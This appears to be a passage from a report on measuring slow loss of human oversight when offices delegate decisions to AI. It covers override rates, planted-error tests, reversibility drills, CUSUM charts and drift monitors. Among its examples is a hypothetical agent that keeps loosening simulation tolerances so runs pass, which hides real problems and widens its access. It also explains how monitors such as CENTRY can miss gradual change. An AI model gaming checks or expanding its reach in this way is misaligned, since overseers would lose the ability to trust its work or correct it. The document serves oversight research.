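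The benefits office can't tell from a falling override rate alone whether caseworkers overrule the system less often because it makes better decisions or because they have stopped looking. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which suggests real improvement. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, however, Sahoo (2026) interprets a declining rate of challenges as a sign that people are losing the capacity to object. Old files with known errors would help the office find out why its rate is falling, and can also show whether reviewers' standards are slipping.

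The rate can also fall because people change how they supervise. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one, but they interrupt the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. An office that counted only refusals would miss the interruptions.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends tests with planted errors, which the software blocks before they can do harm. If caseworkers typically approved a ten-page file in four seconds, the approval times alone would almost be enough to show that they weren't reviewing it properly. But some customers can't get such records from their supplier. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 12 of 30 agents offered no monitoring of use or only told users when they had reached a usage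 limit.

The other indicator in this group is traceability. Each quarter, the office could draw 50 old decisions at random and try to establish who or what made each one, on what information and with which version of the software. Shu and Wei offer a proof that traceability falls towards zero as AI-mediated decisions multiply, but they assume that it is inversely proportional to the number of paths a decision can take, so the result is close to the assumption. Even a complete log can mislead, because it may name the caseworker who clicked "confirm" even if that person never opened the file.

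### Dependence

Narayanan and Nagaraj draw a dependency graph to see how much would stop if one part failed. Each AI agent is a point, with an arrow to every agent that uses its output. When an agent fails its test, the software blocks every agent reachable by following the arrows from it. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others. The benefits office could count the functions downstream of its main supplier and compare the total with the one from its first graph.

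The simulation doesn't test whether real failures spread along these arrows, because the blocking rule assumes that they do. The rule also responds only to failures. In the hospital example, System A would pass its test after the update, so the software would not block the alarms that depend on it. The hospital could still use the graph to see which vendors to warn, but the graph can show only the dependencies that someone has declared.

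Dependence also includes lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier. Burnat and Davidson suggest several ways to estimate it, including the number of connections that work with only one provider, the cost of retraining a replacement and how often customers switch. Their model divides a customer's ability to obtain redress by 1 + s, where s is the cost of switching, so the customer keeps half of that ability when s = 1 and a tenth when s = 9. They don't explain how to convert a count of connections into a value of s.

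Both kinds of count can mislead. Customers who never switch may be unable to leave, or they may be satisfied. An office with two vendors may be more dependent than it looks if both vendors rent the same underlying model.

To measure staff skill, the colonoscopy studies compared how well doctors performed without AI before and after AI was introduced. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a related test for AI companies. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that research until they could. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but Bodkin and colleagues note that these figures don't measure whether staff understand the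 work.

The proposal also includes a calculation of how many audits a company would need. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. A small number of audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but may miss its early stages. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and the proposal has not been tried.

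Counting trained staff is much easier, but a caseworker who learned to rank claims by hand ten years ago may no longer be able to do it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduling regular practice to prevent this.

### Reversibility

An office can measure reversibility with a drill. Once a quarter, one team switches the AI system off and decides claims by hand, while someone records how long the team takes to reach its old speed and accuracy and how much overtime it works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* defines similar measures for when a person takes over from an agent, and separates the time they take to acknowledge the alert from the time they take to gain competent control. A caseworker might log in within five minutes but need three weeks to work competently again.

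DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, likewise wants organisations to test whether they can undo, under stress, an approved change that has turned out to be wrong. Published drill results for AI systems are hard to find, so the benefits office could compare later drills only with its own first one.

Drill results overstate an office's readiness if it holds the drills on quiet days with its best team. They are also weak evidence of how the whole office would cope, because one team may manage for a day with help from colleagues who would all be busy in a real outage.

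A drill is still needed even when few actions are irreversible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible, as classified by Claude. That is reassuring about single actions, but, as with the office's forty changes, it doesn't show that they could all be undone together.

### Following the system as a whole

Some researchers want to assess the direction of the whole system. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It can get the run to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, which may hide a real problem in the physics. One such change might be reasonable, but someone who read six months of records might find that the agent had loosened a tolerance in almost every run and had gained access to more systems.

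DeBardeleben calls this kind of review long-horizon auditing. The auditor, who must be separate from the component that took the actions, asks whether a sequence of permitted actions is extending the system's reach or weakening people's ability to reconstruct and undo its work. This is the right question for cumulative risk, but the proposal has no metric, baseline or data. An audit of the agent's records would also miss changes among the staff.

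In *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, Basir (2026) suggests that auditors track "reachability pressure", meaning how close a system is to a state that its operator has declared unacceptable. If the benefits office decides that it must never have fewer than 20 trained caseworkers, it is closer to that state with 22 than with 26, however slowly the number fell. The advantage is that the office has to name the unacceptable state first. Basir sets out a formal language for describing such states but gives no formula for reachability pressure and no measurements.

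Shu and Wei do offer a formula. They define a decision-maker's control mass as

control mass = decisions per period × average impact × reach × φ,

where φ (phi) is the share of its decisions that can take effect without "substantive external reversal". In their model, whoever has the largest control mass is the effective centre of control. The factor φ improves on the plain unreviewed share, because a review in which the caseworker never opens the file doesn't count as substantive.

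The formula as a whole is harder to use. Suppose the office makes 100,000 decisions a year, all with an impact and reach of 1, and the AI system makes 10% of them without review. The system's control mass is then 10,000. The caseworkers together have 90,000, so they are in control until the system's share passes 50%. But if the office counts its 30 caseworkers separately, each has 3,000, and the AI system has been in control since the first day. Shu and Wei's definition seems to allow either method. They acknowledge that their model needs calibration in particular sectors, and until someone calibrates it, an office would learn more from φ alone.

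### Rates borrowed from other fields

A model could in principle use such indicators to forecast when an institution will no longer be able to recover. Sahoo attempts this in a model of policy myopia, the tendency of governments to deal with visible crises and neglect slow ones. Each year, people's capacity to make decisions shrinks by up to 8%, in proportion to the share of decisions they have delegated to AI, and by another 9% if they don't use it. An institution that delegated everything would lose 17% of its capacity a year, and half of it in under four years. In the main scenario, the institution becomes unable to recover after 15 to 20 years.

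Nobody measured these rates in institutions that had delegated decisions to AI in this way. The 8% rests largely on studies of outsourcing, defence contracting and a prison service under privatisation. The 9% rests partly on research into memory and skill. "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory" is cited as a source for a skill loss of 10% to 20% a month, though its title suggests that it found no decay over time. The conversion to yearly rates is also doubtful, since a loss of 10% a month would compound to about 72% in a year.

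Sahoo also runs the model with lower and higher rates, which puts the point of no return anywhere between 8 and 50 years. That range is too wide for an office to decide whether to start training people now or decades from now. The office would do better to test its own caseworkers every quarter.

### Four quarters in the benefits office

Using invented figures, suppose the benefits office raises the unreviewed share by 0.9 points three times each quarter, with each increase below the 1-point limit. The system's new permissions also pass their own checks.

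| | Start | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of every check on a single change | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Decisions without review | 10.0% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 18.1% | 20.8% |
| Types of action the system may take | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Reviewed decisions that caseworkers overrule | 8.0% | 7.1% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 40 | 34 | 31 | 28 | 23 | 20 |
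| Old decisions traced, out of 50 | 48 | 47 | 44 | 43 | 39 |
| Functions that rely on the main supplier, out of 12 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Caseworkers who pass a test of ranking by hand | 26 | 24 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| Working days to return to manual work | 6 | 8 | 11 | 17 | 25 |
| Cost of returning, in thousands of euros | 40 | 55 | 80 | 130 | 200 |

Few of these figures would worry a director who compared each quarter with the one before. A fall from 34 planted errors to 31 could easily be chance. The comparison with the first column is much more worrying, particularly because all the indicators have moved in the same direction.

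The override rate has halved, from 8% to 4%, but it can't be interpreted by itself because caseworkers now catch only 50% of planted errors, down from 85%. If they catch real errors at the same rate and seldom overrule a correct decision, the system was wrong in about 9.4% of reviewed cases at the start (8 ÷ 0.85) and is wrong in 8% now (4 ÷ 0.5). That would mean the system has improved a little and most of the fall in overrides comes from inattention.

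If the system is wrong as often in unreviewed decisions as in reviewed ones, the share of all decisions with uncorrected errors has risen from about 2.2% to 4.8%. Two thirds of today's uncorrected errors are in decisions that a caseworker reviewed, so an office that tracked only the share of decisions that go unreviewed would have missed most of the problem.

If the office needs 20 trained caseworkers to take over, it had too few in the fourth quarter. Training takes a year, so their replacements should have started at about the time of the first change.

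### Gaming and intrusion

People judged by a number tend to improve the number. If the director has to keep the unreviewed share below 15%, the quickest way is to send more decisions to caseworkers who confirm them without reading them. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who similarly complained that the more concrete a fixed limit on automated research is, the less it has to do with the danger.

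Narayanan and Nagaraj cap tool scores partly to prevent gaming, and they prove that extra tools alone can never lift an agent out of the lowest tier. But an operator who wants less scrutiny has no reason to inflate the score, and could instead merge four tools for irreversible changes into one. This would cut their total weight from 20 to 5 without limiting what the agent can do.

The best defence against cheating is to use indicators that are hard to game all at once. For example, sending files to inattentive caseworkers lowers the unreviewed share, but those caseworkers should also catch fewer planted errors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures for AI companies, including lists of what AI may do without approval, and recommend reading them in combination because none is reliable alone. Surprise also helps. In Bodkin and colleagues'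 audits, staff learn only shortly before the meeting that an auditor has chosen their project, so they have little time to study for it. A full drill is probably the hardest to fake because the team has to actually decide the claims.

Measurement can also intrude on people's privacy. One of Chan and colleagues' measures uses software to track how researchers spend their time, and they list privacy as a problem to solve first. In the benefits office, a record of how long each caseworker takes over each file could easily be used to rank caseworkers by speed. The office could report these times only for whole teams. It could also adopt Bodkin and colleagues' rule that a poor result must not count against anyone in a performance review.

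Tracing old decisions also affects claimants' privacy, because it means keeping their medical and financial details for longer. An AI model can read the records in place of people to protect privacy, as in Anthropic's studies, but the company's researchers then couldn't check the model's classifications against the original data.

Permission lists, supplier counts and drills involve little surveillance of individuals, so an office that worries about intrusion could start with them. Using only these would be a mistake, because in the four-quarter example the planted errors revealed why the override rate had fallen. Staff can accept such tests more easily if they know in advance that some files are planted, even though they don't know which.

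## How well statistical methods detect slow change

When an indicator in the benefits office gets slightly worse each month, the director has to decide when to investigate. A control chart sets that point in advance, so it doesn't depend on how worried the director is. Factories have used these charts since the 1920s to detect when a machine is going out of adjustment.

### Two kinds of control chart

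To set up a chart, the office first records an indicator while things are going normally. From these readings it calculates the average and the standard deviation, which measures how far readings typically lie from the average. It then converts each new reading into z, the number of standard deviations it lies from the average in the worrying direction.

A Shewhart chart checks each reading separately and gives an alarm when one is more than three standard deviations from the average. If nothing has changed and the readings follow a bell curve, a false alarm occurs about once in 370 readings.

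A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations. After each reading, the office updates a running sum S:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k).

The office subtracts a constant allowance, k, each time so that ordinary fluctuations don't build up. People usually set k to half the size of the shift they want to detect. If the result is negative, the sum resets to zero, so a good year can't offset a later decline. The chart gives an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h.

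The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares how many readings the two charts need on average before they raise an alarm. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a blog post by the statistical software maker JMP, adds the figures for a very small shift.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
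| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A CUSUM chart detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as a Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. It is slower only for large, sudden shifts, so people often run both charts together.

The figure of 465 applies to an office that keeps two sums, one for rises and one for falls. Tables from another software company, SAS, give about 931 for a single sum like the one in the formula. A single sum is enough for an indicator that is worrying in only one direction.

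Individual results vary widely around these averages. About one time in ten, a Shewhart chart would take more than 100 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation. If nothing had changed, it would have a 24% chance of giving a false alarm within its first 100 readings.

With monthly readings, 44 readings take almost four years. Switching to weekly readings hardly speeds up detection with the CUSUM chart if the fluctuations are pure chance. A week contains only about a quarter as many decisions as a month, so the standard deviation doubles and the same change becomes a shift of only half a standard deviation. The chart then needs 38 weeks, or about nine months, instead of ten months, and false alarms come about every 9 years instead of every 39.

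An office can also lower k to look for smaller shifts. In the tables from SAS, a chart with k = 0.25 and h = 8 detects a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation after 84 readings on average instead of 139, but it gives a false alarm every 368 readings. With monthly readings, detection would still take seven years on average.

### Override rates worked by hand

Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office normally overrule 8.0% of the decisions they review, with a month-to-month standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The invented monthly rates below match the earlier example's averages for the first two quarters, then keep falling. Because the concern is a falling rate, z is 8.0 minus the month's rate.

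| Month | Override rate | z | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 0.1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 6.6% | 1.4 | 0.9 | |
| 3 | 6.8% | 1.2 | 1.6 | |
| 4 | 6.5% | 1.5 | 2.6 | |
| 5 | 5.3% | 2.7 | 4.8 | |
| 6 | 6.2% | 1.8 | 6.1 | CUSUM |
| 7 | 5.6% | 2.4 | 8.0 | CUSUM |
| 8 | 4.9% | 3.1 | 10.6 | CUSUM and Shewhart |

In month 5, for example, the sum is 2.6 + 2.7 − 0.5 = 4.8, just under the limit. In month 6 it rises to 6.1, above the limit, even though the rate is higher than in month 5. The Shewhart chart gives no alarm until month 8, when the rate first falls below 5.0%.

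The sum also helps date the change. It was last at zero in month 1, so the decline probably began soon after. Dividing the sum, 6.1, by the five months since then and adding back k gives an average fall of 1.72 points, to about 6.3%.

The alarm in month 6 would still come too late to prevent the shortage of trained caseworkers in the earlier example, because replacements wouldn't be ready until month 18.

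A signal on a CUSUM chart doesn't show what caused it. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied these charts to a year of births and found 27 babies with low Apgar scores (ratings of a newborn's condition), ten more than expected. The paper recommends checking the data for errors before looking for other causes, because a signal doesn't necessarily mean care has become worse.

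The average delays given earlier assume that the process jumps to a new level and stays there. If an indicator instead worsens by 0.1 standard deviations every month, and we ignore random fluctuations for simplicity, the CUSUM starts to grow in month 6 and passes its alarm threshold of 5 in month 15. The Shewhart chart first gives an alarm in month 31.

Both dates depend on a fixed baseline. If the office recalculated its average every month from the previous six months, each new reading would be only 0.35 standard deviations worse than the average. That is less than k, so the sum would stay at zero however long the decline lasted.

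### Heart surgery and Harold Shipman

Much of the evidence on how these charts work outside factories comes from medicine. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* followed 3,983 patients who had open heart surgery. A comparison of calendar years, adjusted for how ill the patients were, found no significant variation in deaths. When the researchers monitored the same operations continuously, the death rate crossed their control limits twice. A yearly comparison can miss a bad period that runs from autumn to spring, because it splits that period between two years. The crossings would have given the hospital a reason to investigate, though they don't prove that the surgery had become worse.

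Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered about 250 patients over more than two decades, according to the public inquiry. Most were older people, whom he typically killed with an injection of diamorphine before certifying a natural cause of death. A single certificate attributing an 80-year-old's death to heart disease would have seemed ordinary, but the number of certificates was suspicious.

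Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, examined whether a running statistical test would have revealed him. Such a test is closely related to a CUSUM chart. It compares two hypotheses, for example that a doctor's patients die at the expected rate or at twice that rate, and adds up the evidence year by year. If E deaths are expected in a year and O occur, the year adds

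O × ln 2 − E

to the total. A common rule gives an alarm at about 4.6, where the records fit the doubled rate about 99 times better than the normal one.

Suppose a doctor's older patients would normally have 10 deaths a year. If 20 die each year, the total rises by about 3.9 a year and passes 4.6 in the second year. If 15 die each year, it rises by only 0.4 a year and takes 12 years, by which time there have been 60 extra deaths. (The numbers are illustrative and leave out random variation.)

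Spiegelhalter's team applied their test to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. It would have given an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the death rate used for comparison. Police arrested Shipman in 1998, so the later alarm would have saved few lives compared with the earlier one. The choice of comparison was therefore as important as the statistical method. The team also analysed a doctor already known to be a murderer, whereas a regulator in 1985 would have had to monitor every doctor without knowing which one to suspect.

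### False alarms among thousands of doctors

Suppose a regulator keeps a monthly CUSUM chart for each of 10,000 doctors, all of them innocent, which gives 120,000 readings a year. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a one-sided chart gives a false alarm every 931 readings on average, or about 129 a year across all the doctors. Raising the threshold h to 6 reduces this to about 47 a year, but increases the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 months to 12.4. The higher threshold is worth the extra delay if each investigation is expensive.

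Real doctors are harder to monitor than this calculation suggests, because their patients differ. A doctor who looks after several nursing homes will sign many death certificates for innocent reasons. *Following Shipman* (2003) tested CUSUM charts on annual deaths in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. About 3.3% of the family doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold. At the same rate, a country with 30,000 family doctors would have to investigate about 1,000 of them and would probably find at most one murderer.

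In later simulations, charts of deaths across a whole medical practice were unlikely to reveal a doctor who killed fewer than 30 patients in three years. Critics of the simulations replied that monitoring is mainly useful for improving care, just as a temperature chart is useful even though it misses some infections.

A unit at Imperial College has routinely used statistical methods to monitor English hospitals since 2007. It produces monthly alerts when deaths from a particular diagnosis or procedure are unusually high at a hospital trust. According to *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, the alerts played a critical part in detecting the problems at Mid Staffordshire, a trust whose poor care led to a public inquiry.

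About one in five of the alerts could be due to chance, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. Chance also makes it difficult to judge whether the system saves lives. The relative risk of death was 38% lower a month after an alert and 52% lower after six months. But an unusually bad period is often followed by a more normal one even if nobody does anything, and much of the fall came before hospitals were likely to have made changes.

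The problem is more manageable for benefits offices because there are fewer of them. If thirty offices each kept monthly charts for eight indicators, they would have 240 charts and about three false alarms a year. This estimate assumes that the readings fluctuate independently, but monthly figures from the same office often don't.

### Accumulating bias

Similar methods can monitor AI systems. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* describes RiskGate, a program that compares an AI agent's recent behaviour with its behaviour in a reference period. It also compares the agent's decisions about one group with its decisions about everyone else. The second comparison is meant to catch bias that reinforces itself. A system with few records about a small group may set stricter thresholds for that group and block more of its requests. If the system then counts those blocks as signs of risk, it becomes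 even stricter with the group.

A reactive check, which someone runs only after a complaint, could easily miss the early stages of a slow change. Suppose the benefits office reviews 500 disabled claimants and 5,000 others each month, and the system suspends 5% of the disabled claimants' payments and 4% of the others'. In one month, the standard test for comparing two percentages gives a score of about 1.1. Scores above 2 rarely occur by chance, so the office would find nothing unusual. If it adds up the counts for twelve months, the same gap gives a score of about 3.7, which is strong evidence of a real difference.

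If the office repeats the test every month with the same cut-off, though, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. With a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, ten looks at a growing set of data raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%. Statisticians have developed "anytime-valid" tests, which let people look as often as they like but require stronger evidence.

This arithmetic shows why a running count helps, but it isn't a test of RiskGate. Its designers have so far given only worked examples and left measuring its performance to later work. They cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which agents' success rate fell by 42%, with drift typically starting after 73 interactions. If that is realistic, a busy agent could drift within a day, and a monthly chart would be much too slow.

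### Inputs that look the same

A bank often learns that a card payment was fraudulent only weeks later, when the customer complains. Until then, the bank has to monitor its fraud detector indirectly. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested how well this works on a public set of about 590,000 card transactions. The transactions were real, but Solozobov inserted artificial changes and simulated waiting periods of 30 to 180 days.

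The monitoring tracked proxies, such as shifts in the incoming data and in the fraud detector's scores. When the incoming transactions changed, it detected the change in every monitoring window. When the transactions looked the same but different ones were now fraudulent, it missed the change. A better algorithm wouldn't solve this, because this kind of change doesn't appear in the data being monitored.

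The same could happen in the benefits office. Suppose a new law makes some people newly eligible. They send in the same kinds of forms as last year and the AI system gives the same answers, but more of those answers are now wrong. Charts of the forms, the answers and the system's confidence would all stay flat.

Some tools try to avoid the delay by estimating accuracy from the system's confidence. If a system is 90% sure about each of 1,000 decisions and its confidence has been reliable, about 900 should be right. But a change in the law makes the old confidence levels unreliable. Solozobov notes that the estimates are then usually too high, just when an accurate figure matters most.

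A monitor that treats every change in inputs as a problem will also cause false alarms and unnecessary retraining. Inputs can change without making decisions worse, for instance when an office starts to receive more claims from young people whose cases are simple.

### Agents that modify themselves

Some AI agents keep a memory between tasks and can edit the file that describes how they should behave. An auditor could save the original file as a fixed baseline and compare it with the current one. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether restoring the original file also restores the original behaviour.

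The agent ran on the language model GPT-4.1 mini. Its original file contained instructions to give careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, while an edited version contained instructions to give quick, decisive ones. While using the edited version, the agent also built up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. It then advised on five risky situations, such as a suspicious payment, and a second model scored how strongly its answers showed the decisive style.

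| Condition | Decisive style (higher = stronger) |
|---|---|
| Original file, no memories | 2.0 |
| Edited file, with memories | 7.0 |
| Original file restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

About two thirds of the change (3.4 of 5 points) remained after Tallam restored the file, but an auditor who compared only the files would have found no difference.

The experiment tested a real model but was small and artificial, with only five tasks and one family of models. The comparison group had no memories, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from those particular memories. An agent with notes about impatient users could also be expected to give quick answers. Still, an auditor can repeat the same five tasks every month and chart the scores, which would detect a change in behaviour whether it came from the file or from the memory.

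### Estimating hidden risk

Charts track quantities that someone can record, whereas *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a way to estimate risk that is not observed directly. The system monitors an AI system's inputs and outputs and infers how risky its data, hardware and model probably are. If an estimate is too high, CENTRY can intervene, for example by cutting off an unreliable source of information.

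Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. CENTRY assigns a probability of 96% to a cautious answer and 4% to a confident answer without sources. When the assistant gives a confident answer without sources, CENTRY calculates its "surprise" as −ln(0.04) ≈ 3.2. This exceeds a threshold of 2.5, so CENTRY flags the answer. It attributes the problem to the assistant's data and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give another confident answer. They chose all of these numbers, so this is neither an experiment nor a simulation.

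A gradual change could stay below the surprise threshold because CENTRY continually updates its probability estimates from the behaviour it observes. If confident answers slowly became more common and their estimated probability rose to 9%, the surprise would be −ln(0.09) ≈ 2.4, which is below the threshold, so CENTRY would no longer flag them. The separate estimates of long-term risk might still rise, since Banerjee and Raju designed them to change slowly and capture lasting problems, but nobody has shown that they would.

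The paper also proves limits on false alarms and on the average delay before detection. For example, if the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the normal estimate, the chance of a false alarm at any moment is at most about 0.6%. The limit on delay assumes that the change is sudden and lasting, and that CENTRY is supplied in advance with the system's behavior after the change and uses this information from the moment the change begins. Neither condition holds for a slow change that nobody has noticed. Banerjee and Raju describe these conditions as restrictive for real-world shifts.

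An AI system used to measure compliance also makes errors. *Who judges the judges?* tested how well four small language models could assess 49 prompts and answers for compliance with rules such as the AI Act. On yes-or-no checklists, the models agreed with the reference answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, where random guessing would agree half the time. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. An office that reordered its checklist could therefore trigger an alarm even if the monitored system hadn't changed. The office should test the judge every month on the same set of cases with known answers and chart those results separately.

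### Early warning signals

A control chart shows that an indicator has moved. Some researchers hope to detect that a system is becoming fragile before its average moves. As Marten Scheffer and colleagues explained in *Nature* in 2009, systems close to some tipping points recover more and more slowly from small disturbances. For example, the benefits office might normally clear the backlog from a public holiday within two weeks. If it later needs six weeks to clear a similar backlog, the office may be losing its ability to cope with a larger shock, even if the average waiting time is still normal.

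A simple model shows what to look for. Suppose a fraction a of each month's disturbance is left over in the next month, and random shocks of variance σ² arrive every month. The variance of the indicator is then

σ² / (1 − a²).

If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ². Successive readings also become more alike, because more of each disturbance carries over. These two changes are the classic early warning signals.

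Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to an American lake to change its food web, and reported in 2011 that statistical warning signals had appeared more than a year before the change was complete. But they were watching for a change they were causing themselves, and they had an undisturbed lake nearby for comparison.

Tests on ordinary monitoring data have been much less encouraging. In 2023, Duncan O'Brien and colleagues examined plankton records from lakes around the world. They found few changes of the kind the theory describes, and most of the signals predicted abrupt change no better than chance. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers processed the data. Methods that combined several species did slightly better, while a recent machine learning method did poorly.

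These signals would probably work even worse in an office. With twelve monthly readings and a true a of 0.5, the estimate of a would typically be off by about 0.25, so the office would need years of data to track a rise with any confidence. Variance can also increase for harmless reasons, such as a new batch of seasonal claims. Many slow changes involve no tipping point, so they would not produce these signals. The office would learn more from measuring how long it takes to return to manual work.

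### Slow changes that need outcome data

Without outcomes, no monitoring method can detect a growing share of wrong decisions if the inputs, the decisions and the system's confidence all look the same as before. This applies to the change in the law and to the fraud that Solozobov's proxies missed. Late outcomes only delay detection, but some outcomes never arrive. For example, a claimant who is wrongly refused and doesn't appeal looks the same in the records as one who is rightly refused.

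Charts also miss harm that has been constant from the beginning. If the benefits system has always ranked claims with handwritten letters too low, a chart that uses the system's first year as its baseline will include the resulting delays in that baseline and show no change. The office would need to compare its results with correct decisions or with an office that doesn't have the problem. The same problem applies to Shipman, because a doctor's own past death rate is a poor baseline if he was already killing people.

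The office can create its own outcome data. Each month it could choose 100 claims at random, including some that the system decided alone, and have experienced caseworkers decide them again without seeing the first decision. Suppose the normal error rate is 5%. In a sample of 100, chance gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so a rise to 8% is a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations. A CUSUM chart would detect that shift after roughly six or seven months, or about three months with 400 claims a month.

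When caseworkers recheck a sample of the system's decisions, they can find the errors that an experienced caseworker would recognise. If their judgement declines, they will increasingly agree with the system's mistakes, and the chart of errors found will show an improvement. Files with planted errors would reveal the decline, but the office has to prepare them while it still has people who can decide claims reliably.

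## Rules that turn a trend into a binding decision

Even if a control chart raises an alarm in the benefits office in month 6, the director can ignore it. In British Columbia, crossing a threshold led only to more study. Some rules leave decision-makers less choice. Radiation protection rules cap a worker's total exposure, banking rules tie the capital banks must hold to the growth of credit, and some product approvals expire on a set date unless the holder earns a new one.

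### A running total for radiation

Nuclear plant workers wear dosimeters, small devices that record how much radiation they receive. Doses are measured in millisieverts (mSv), and the average person receives about 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources. In 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, recommended a limit of 100 mSv over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. A worker who receives 45 mSv in the first year has 55 left for the next four. The EU normally allows 20 mSv a year, while the United States allows 50.

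These limits renew, so they restrict the rate of exposure, as Apple's daily privacy budget did. They also cap the total, because careers end. At 20 mSv a year, a worker can receive at most 800 mSv in 40 years. An AI system has no fixed working life, so a yearly allowance for new authority would not cap the total it could accumulate.

Adding doses makes sense because radiation protection assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the total dose. A 2023 *BMJ* study of about 310,000 nuclear workers broadly supports this assumption. Its estimate implies that 100 mSv raises a worker's death rate from solid cancers by about 5%. The limit therefore marks a level of risk that regulators consider tolerable, and workers just below it are only slightly safer than those just above it.

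The employer has to keep the worker away from further exposure. British employers must also investigate when someone's dose passes 15 mSv in a year, which is well below the limit. A worker's total carries over from one employer to the next. European contractors take their dose records from plant to plant, and American plants have to find out how much radiation a new arrival has already received that year.

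According to the UN's scientific committee on radiation, the average yearly dose of monitored workers in the nuclear fuel cycle fell from 4.4 mSv in the late 1970s to 1.0 mSv in 2000–2002. The limits probably explain only a small part of this drop. The average was already far below them, it was falling before 1990, and employers have a separate duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The limits matter most for the few workers with high doses. An employer can also meet every personal limit by spreading a high-exposure job over more people, which leaves the combined dose of the workforce unchanged.

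Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the Japanese government raised the emergency dose limit for workers from 100 to 250 mSv, and six workers exceeded even that. The government had to announce the increase, which was defensible because the alternative was to withdraw people from reactors that were melting down. Later that year, a manager at a subcontractor told workers to cover their dosimeters with lead so that they could stay on the job longer. A hard limit gives people a reason to hide their readings, especially if they lose wages when they reach it.

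### A capital buffer tied to credit

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. Under this rule, banks build up extra capital while credit is growing unusually fast, and the authorities let them draw on it when the financial system is under stress.

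The committee published a formula as a guide. It takes total credit to households and companies as a percentage of GDP and subtracts the long-run trend of that percentage. The result is the credit-to-GDP gap, in percentage points. The guide buffer, as a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, is

- 0 if the gap is 2 or less,
- 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8 if the gap is between 2 and 10,
- 2.5 if the gap is 10 or more.

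If credit stands at 156% of GDP and the trend at 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the guide gives 1.25%. A bank with 100 billion euros of risk-weighted assets would need another 1.25 billion in capital. Banks normally get up to a year to raise it, but a reduction in the requirement takes effect at once.

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found the gap to be the best single warning sign of crises several years ahead. In tests on past crises, it typically scores around 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. This means that the gap is higher in a randomly chosen quarter from the run-up to a crisis than in one from a calm period about 80% of the time. It still produces many false alarms, because crises are rare. Suppose one quarter in ten precedes a crisis, and a threshold catches 75% of those quarters but also flags 20% of the calm ones. Only about 29% of its signals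 would come before a crisis.

Each quarter, the authorities recalculate the trend from all the data so far, so a long credit boom pulls the trend up and shrinks the gap. After the boom, the inflated trend can keep the gap negative for years, even if credit starts to grow quickly again. The Federal Reserve economists Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found in 2011 that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because the trend is hard to estimate for the most recent quarters. The ratio of credit to GDP can also rise in a recession because GDP falls.

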